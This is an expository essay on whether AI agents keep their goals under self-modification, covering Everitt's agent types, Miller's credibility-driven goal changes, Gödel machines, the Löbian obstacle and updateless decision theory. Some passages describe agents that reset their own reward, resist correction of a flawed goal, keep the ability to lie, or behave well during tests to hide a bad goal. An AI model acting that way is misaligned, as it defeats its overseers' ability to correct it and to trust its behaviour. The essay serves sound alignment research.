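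The evidence from existing systems mostly favours Bostrom. In reinforcement learning, programmers choose a reward function and the system learns to score highly on it. Dung notes that this works for almost any reward function, including pointless ones. Game-playing programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. But these programs are skilled only at narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce a system that can handle most complex real-world problems. He also warns that a system's final goal is harder to identify if programmers trained it another way.

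Researchers could test this by training otherwise similar systems towards different final goals and comparing how capable they become across many kinds of task. If systems with callous goals kept falling behind on problems that have nothing to do with morality, Railton's hypothesis would gain support. A single system that was highly capable in general and clearly had a bad final goal would refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals. It would be difficult to establish what a system's final goal was, because a capable system with a bad goal could have good reason to behave well during the test.

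## Whether goals and self-trust survive self-modification

A machine that makes paperclips and can edit its own code could give itself a different goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would normally not want to. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain his reasoning with a machine that considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so the old goal will probably win.

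Dung relied on the same reasoning when he doubted that such a machine would have a motive to reconsider its aims. But the reasoning depends on the machine judging the future by its present goal and foreseeing what a change would do, and an agent may do neither.

### Three ways to judge a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. In the paper's model, an agent acts on the world at every step and also chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. In another version, it chooses its next policy, the rule that picks its actions. No real agent could rewrite itself so freely, but an agent that would leave its goal alone with this much freedom should also do so with less.

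Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, which returns a reward between 0 and 1. The designers want it to look for good moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that resets its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board.

Whether an agent that can modify itself does so depends on how it values the future. A hedonistic agent rates each future situation by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its code could not change. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that it will act on any changes to its code.

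Suppose the reward averages 0.6 per move if the agent plays properly and 0.1 if it moves carelessly, as it would once every outcome satisfied it completely. Suppose also that the agent counts each move for 10 per cent less than the one before, which makes a steady reward of r worth 10r in total. The agents then value their options like this:

| Agent | Leaving its goal alone | Using the command |
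|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, resetting its utility function at every step is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may wreck its own code by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under its original utility function.

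The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse than its original one after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so adopting the new policy would lower its expected utility. An optimal agent therefore doesn't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The agent may still adopt code that would behave badly in situations it will never reach.

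Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent of this kind will not modify itself if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties.

The result is only partly reassuring, because a realistic agent protects a bad goal as well as a good one. If the designers made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If they wanted it to keep learning its goal from people, it may prefer to stop learning. It could also tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, since the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the agent's inputs.

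Perhaps the hedonistic chess player never really changes its goal, because it only ever wanted high ratings. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar machine, which keeps a count of its successes in memory and discovers that it can edit the count. They think the machine's goal was always to have a large number in memory, and that its builders were wrong about this. Whether or not the chess player's goal changed, the designers' sentence "win at chess" described what they hoped for, and the agent's method of rating the future determined whether it would keep trying to win.

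### When other agents can read the goal

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes. Miller and colleagues drop this assumption and consider an agent whose utility function other agents can at least partly see.

In one of their examples, a machine needs help from Alice. Her help would gain it 10 paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would use up 2. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only reduce its output, so it won't keep the promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. But if the machine lets her see it change its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking promises, it will keep its promise. Alice therefore helps, and the machine ends up with 8 paperclips instead of none. The machine thus achieves more of its original goal by replacing that goal.

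Such changes are worthwhile under three conditions. The agent must expect the change to score higher on its current utility function, it must care how others treat it, and those others must be able to observe the change at least partly. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to make such a change. An agent that deals with the same people repeatedly might be able to rely on a good reputation instead, although that is a weak guarantee if the gain from a single betrayal is large enough.

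The changes don't necessarily make the agent nicer. Suppose two parties must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but it gets nothing against an opponent like itself. An agent may also want to remain able to lie. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces.

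An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is. Its silence therefore reveals that the castle is weak, so the attacker destroys the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, its announcements carry no information and the attacker always raids the fields. Suppose the agent loses 100 if its castle is destroyed and 10 if its fields are raided. An agent that can't lie then loses 50 on average, compared with 10 for an agent that can.

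A series of changes can also leave an agent with a goal that its original goal would have ruled out. Suppose a paperclip maker could produce 100 paperclips alone. It allies with a thumbtack maker, and to make the alliance trustworthy, both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. Together they would make 150 of each, so the change serves the paperclip maker's original goal. They then meet a powerful machine whose goal is to make thumbtacks and rid the universe of paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. War would leave them with 40 of each product, worth 40 by their shared goal. Giving in would produce 500 thumbtacks and no paperclips, worth 250. They therefore give in, and the former paperclip maker adopts the goal of eliminating paperclips.

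The agent could have protected itself by including in its new goal a strong dislike of any further change that would be a loss under its original goal. But Miller and colleagues point out that partners will trust an agent less if, while pursuing its earlier goals, it made the new one easier to change. Partners may also worry that the agent has hidden a program that will restore the old goal later.

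Miller and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which many equally advanced machines compete for barely enough resources to survive. Every day each machine plays a game with a randomly chosen partner, and it wins more resources the more weight its goal gives to influencing others. If the machines can't agree to limit this weight, any machine whose goal still gives much weight to paperclips dies out, and the survivors may end up with almost the same utility function. The conclusion of this thought experiment depends heavily on the machines failing to coordinate.

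Miller and colleagues count these cases against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. They seem right to limit their conclusion this way, because intelligence alone doesn't change the goal in any of their examples. The change also requires neighbours who can read the agent's goal and respond to it.

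The agent may also not need to change its goal. Two FairBots cooperate because each can read the other's rule, though neither gives any weight to what the other gets. The paperclip maker could show Alice a rule that makes it keep promises. It would want to delete the rule after she had helped, if it could, which is a reason to change the goal as well. But as Everitt and colleagues note, any policy maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to following the policy. If the agent can't delete its rule, there may be little difference between a promise-keeping rule and a promise-keeping goal.

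### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

One way to guard against bad changes is to require the agent to prove that each change is an improvement before making it. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes such a system, whose initial program has two parts. One interacts with the world by an ordinary method, such as trial and error, and the other searches for proofs.

The proof searcher starts with axioms about the hardware, the rewards and costs of each operation, the environment, the utility function, and the machine's own initial program. Including the program is no harder than writing a program that prints itself. The searcher then generates candidate replacements, together with proofs about them, until it proves a "target theorem", which has this form:

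utility of running this replacement now > utility of continuing with the present program.

The machine then runs the replacement, which can rewrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine divides its time between proof-generating programs according to the probability of success it assigns to each. In phase i, a program with probability P runs for 2ⁱ × P steps, if that is at least one step. A program with probability 1/8 gets 1 step in phase 3, 2 steps in phase 4 and 128 steps in phase 10. This is slow, but the machine can also replace this search method if it proves that another would be better.

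Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine will not accept a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be worth more. Continuing with the present program includes continuing to search, so if waiting were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false. Each switch is therefore the best choice available, given how the machine would otherwise have searched. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not quite enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. A Gödel machine with a false but consistent axiom about its motors might prove that a ruinous replacement was an improvement.

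The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly, because it only needs to determine which is higher. Suppose pressing a lever always earns a reward, but the machine's initial program begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof may then show that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing the lever. As Hibbard reports, Schmidhuber concluded that the machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to its current one.

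A Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it can't prove is one. Schmidhuber accepts this because he thinks people can't do much either when no proof exists. That seems too strong, since engineers often adopt a design because it has done well in tests. Schmidhuber also points out that a proof of a target theorem must account for all the later changes the replacement might make. So if the replacement will also act on proofs, the machine needs some reason to expect those proofs to be right.

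### One parent and one successor

Suppose a laboratory robot takes an action only after proving that the action will not start a fire. It reasons in Peano arithmetic plus some true axioms about the laboratory, and □ here means provability in that system. The robot wants to build a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. Building the successor is an action, so the robot must first prove that the successor won't start a fire. Safe(a) means "action a does not start a fire".

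1. The successor does a only if it has found a proof of Safe(a). From the successor's code, the parent can prove "if the successor does a, then □Safe(a)".
2. The parent needs to prove "if the successor does a, then Safe(a)".
3. The natural way to get from line 1 to line 2 is to use "if □Safe(a), then Safe(a)".
4. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this conditional only for actions that it can already prove safe.

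One possible action is dropping a lit match in the solvent store. The successor will never do this, because it isn't safe and a system with true axioms can't prove that it is. But the parent can't prove that no such proof exists. If it could, it would have shown that the system leaves some statement unproved, and is therefore consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

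The parent could avoid this by checking actions one at a time and restricting its successor to those it has approved. If the successor's search is limited, the parent could instead work through the whole search in advance. Both methods make the parent do the successor's thinking, so there is little point in building a successor that is cleverer or will know more. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff the "Vingean Principle" that one agent should be able to trust another without being able to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

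The robot's designer can reason that the successor is safe because it does only what it has proved to be safe, and whatever the system proves is true. She probably reasoned this way about the parent before switching it on. The parent can't reason this way about a successor that resembles it, because it can't prove that whatever its own system proves is true.

The parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Call the shared system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every axiom of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A". A parent that uses T₁ can complete the argument for a successor that uses T₀. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A robot that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, and so on down the sequence. After a hundred generations, the latest robot uses T₀ and can't approve any successor in this way. A robot that starts with all these systems combined can trust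 each of them, but it still has to choose a particular Tₙ for its successor, which leaves only n further generations that can be approved.

Another option is to require the parent to prove less. It can already prove line 1, that whatever the successor does will be provably safe. If the designer accepts this as enough, Löb's theorem no longer prevents the parent from building the successor. A grandparent can prove only that the successor's actions will be provably provably safe, and each earlier generation adds another "provably". A designer who trusts the system can remove these one at a time and conclude that every generation is safe, but the robots can't in general remove even one. They can therefore be safe without ever proving that their successors are.

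Approving a successor is also easier in some environments than in others. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, reports that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. He shows this for a particular kind of causal graph (a diagram of what affects what).

Another option is to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A logical inductor comes to trust its own later credences. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong's observation removes an obstacle but does not show that any agent will refrain from modifying itself.

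### Choosing as one would have committed to choose

Demski and colleagues look for agents that tile, meaning that the agents' properties persist because the agents do not want to change them in themselves or their successors. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, so an agent tiles if it trusts its later self. A person can also trust a machine in this sense, and a machine that is content to let people switch it off can trust people.

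Many agents would want to change how their later selves decide. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that sees heads and cares only about what it can still gain will refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore want to alter its later self so that it pays.

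Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. An agent that follows it does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in, so it hands over the $10. It could also get Alice's help without rewriting its goal, if she can predict what it will do. A policy of paying her yields 8 paperclips and a policy of cheating yields none, so the agent pays her even after she has helped.

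Dai gave two versions of the theory. In both, the agent uses the probabilities it had before making any observations.

- **UDT 1.0:** for each observation, choose the response with the highest expected utility, given that this is how the agent responds to that observation.
- **UDT 1.1:** choose the whole policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy covers every possible observation.

They can disagree when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose we ask an agent to press a red or a green button. We then erase its memory of the press, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

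UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and chooses green both times. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. Let q be its credence that it will press green on the other occasion. Pressing green is then worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. With q = 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so the agent presses red on both occasions and gets $5. As with the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, its low expectation of green is correct because the agent acts on it. If it could press green and force its later self to do the same, it would expect $10, so it would modify itself to press green.

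Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neither version of UDT strictly prefers to modify itself. The result for UDT 1.1 assumes policy fairness, meaning a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behavior. In their example, a robot could use a soldering iron to change its own circuits, or it could pretend to use the iron and later behave as though it had made the change. Fairness requires these two policies to have the same expected utility.

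**Theorem 1.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

The proof takes any self-modifying policy and replaces each modification with this kind of pretence. The new policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification, so by fairness it is just as good. Therefore, no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification.

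Something like fairness is necessary, because no theorem of this kind could hold in a world where agents were punished for not modifying themselves. The fairness condition also shows why Miller's counterexample need not affect UDT. Alice is fair if she cares only whether the machine will pay her, but unfair if she reads its code and insists on a utility function that penalizes broken promises, because she then refuses to help a machine that would have behaved the same way without the penalty.

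Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with Theorem 1 because UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. Powerful agents also can't realistically work out in advance what to do in every situation. UDT 1.0 considers situations separately, but it needs another assumption, called policy coordination, to exclude cases like the two buttons. The assumption is that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then the agent also rates each response in that policy at least as highly as its actual response to the same observation.

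The two-button case violates this. Pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but the agent with q = 0.2 rates each green press below each red one.

**Theorem 2.** If policy fairness and policy coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never rates a self-modifying action above every action that leaves it unmodified.

1. Suppose that after some observation UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action m. Its actual policy then includes m.
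2. Replace the modifications in this policy with pretence, as before. By fairness, the new policy is just as good overall.
3. By coordination, the agent rates the new policy's response to that observation at least as highly as m.
4. But that response does not modify the agent, so m was not strictly better than every such response. This contradicts line 1.

Demski and colleagues object that the theorem relies too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it considers its own decisions good, not because of anything it knows about how it makes them. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

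Their third theorem comes closer to what they want. Here UDT 1.0 knows that it will make its later choice by UDT 1.0, but it need not know what it will choose. A self-modification can fix only one later response, and it can't trigger further modifications. The argument compares modifying with leaving the later choice alone:

1. By another fairness assumption, forcing a later response is worth as much as pretending to force it, given that the agent will respond that way anyway.
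2. That is worth no more than the best available combination of a present action that doesn't modify the agent and a later response.
3. By assumption, the agent expects a later response that it selects as part of the best combination to be worth at least as much as if it already knew which response that was.
4. It also assumes that its ordinary way of choosing will select the same response. So some present action that leaves the later choice alone is worth at least as much as the modification.

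The assumption in line 3 is still very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The argument also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which they suggest handling with the theory of credences about credences that Christiano and others developed.

A realistic agent has not worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, which creates a further problem for UDT. A logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything, so it would be unwise to follow the commitments it would have made then. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns by thinking longer whenever that is to its advantage. An agent using UDT 1.1 already does this with ordinary evidence. Suppose the predictor's coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers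 only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent refuses to pay when they suggest that the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores them and pays. Demski and colleagues conjecture conditions that might extend this behavior to the results of computation.

### Refusing what one cannot verify

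Rice's theorem appears to set a more general limit on self-modification. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's outputs have a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Therefore, no agent can have a test that correctly classifies every possible rewrite as safe or unsafe.

But an agent that may refuse a rewrite only needs a test that never approves an unsafe one. It can reject safe rewrites that it fails to understand, and it can choose rewrites that are easy to check. Suppose the laboratory robot divides the possible conditions of the building into cool, warm, hot and burning. It then lists every change from one condition to another that it can't rule out under the new code. If no series of these changes leads to burning, the new code is safe. The check always finishes because there are only four conditions, but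 it may reject some safe code because the list includes changes that would never happen.

Schmidhuber gives a similar answer for the Gödel machine. Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible cases, while a machine with a limited life will face only finitely many events. Much of computer science consists of useful results about particular programs or limited classes of programs. Usually nobody knows in advance whether a given program has a provable improvement, and the machine can look for one as a researcher would. Undecidability therefore makes a cautious agent miss some good rewrites without making it accept bad ones.

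The Löbian obstacle is harder to avoid by refusing to build the successor. The troublesome successor follows the parent's own rule, unlike a strange program that defeats every test, and an agent that wants to become more capable would have good reason to build it. The check with four conditions works on code whose effects the robot can list, but it is much less useful for a successor that will design another successor using methods nobody has thought of yet. Approving the first machine in a long line would probably require a general reason to expect each machine to choose the next one well, and the Löbian obstacle affects reasons of that kind.

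People trust their future judgement without proving anything, and an intelligent machine could probably do the same for a few changes to itself. But if it planned a billion changes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal, it should expect about a thousand corruptions. Keeping the total risk near one in a thousand would require a risk of about one in a trillion per change. Ordinary judgement can't provide that much confidence, and it is unclear whether anything except proof can. The machine could make fewer changes, but among Miller's competing machines, one that improved too slowly would not survive.

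Refusing every unverified change also leaves the agent running its present code, which it can't prove safe in general either. A Gödel machine can keep running because its program requires a proof only for switching to new code. The laboratory robot can likewise keep acting on its own proofs for years, but it couldn't approve an exact copy of itself. The designer's rule requires a proof before the robot builds a copy, but not before it keeps running.
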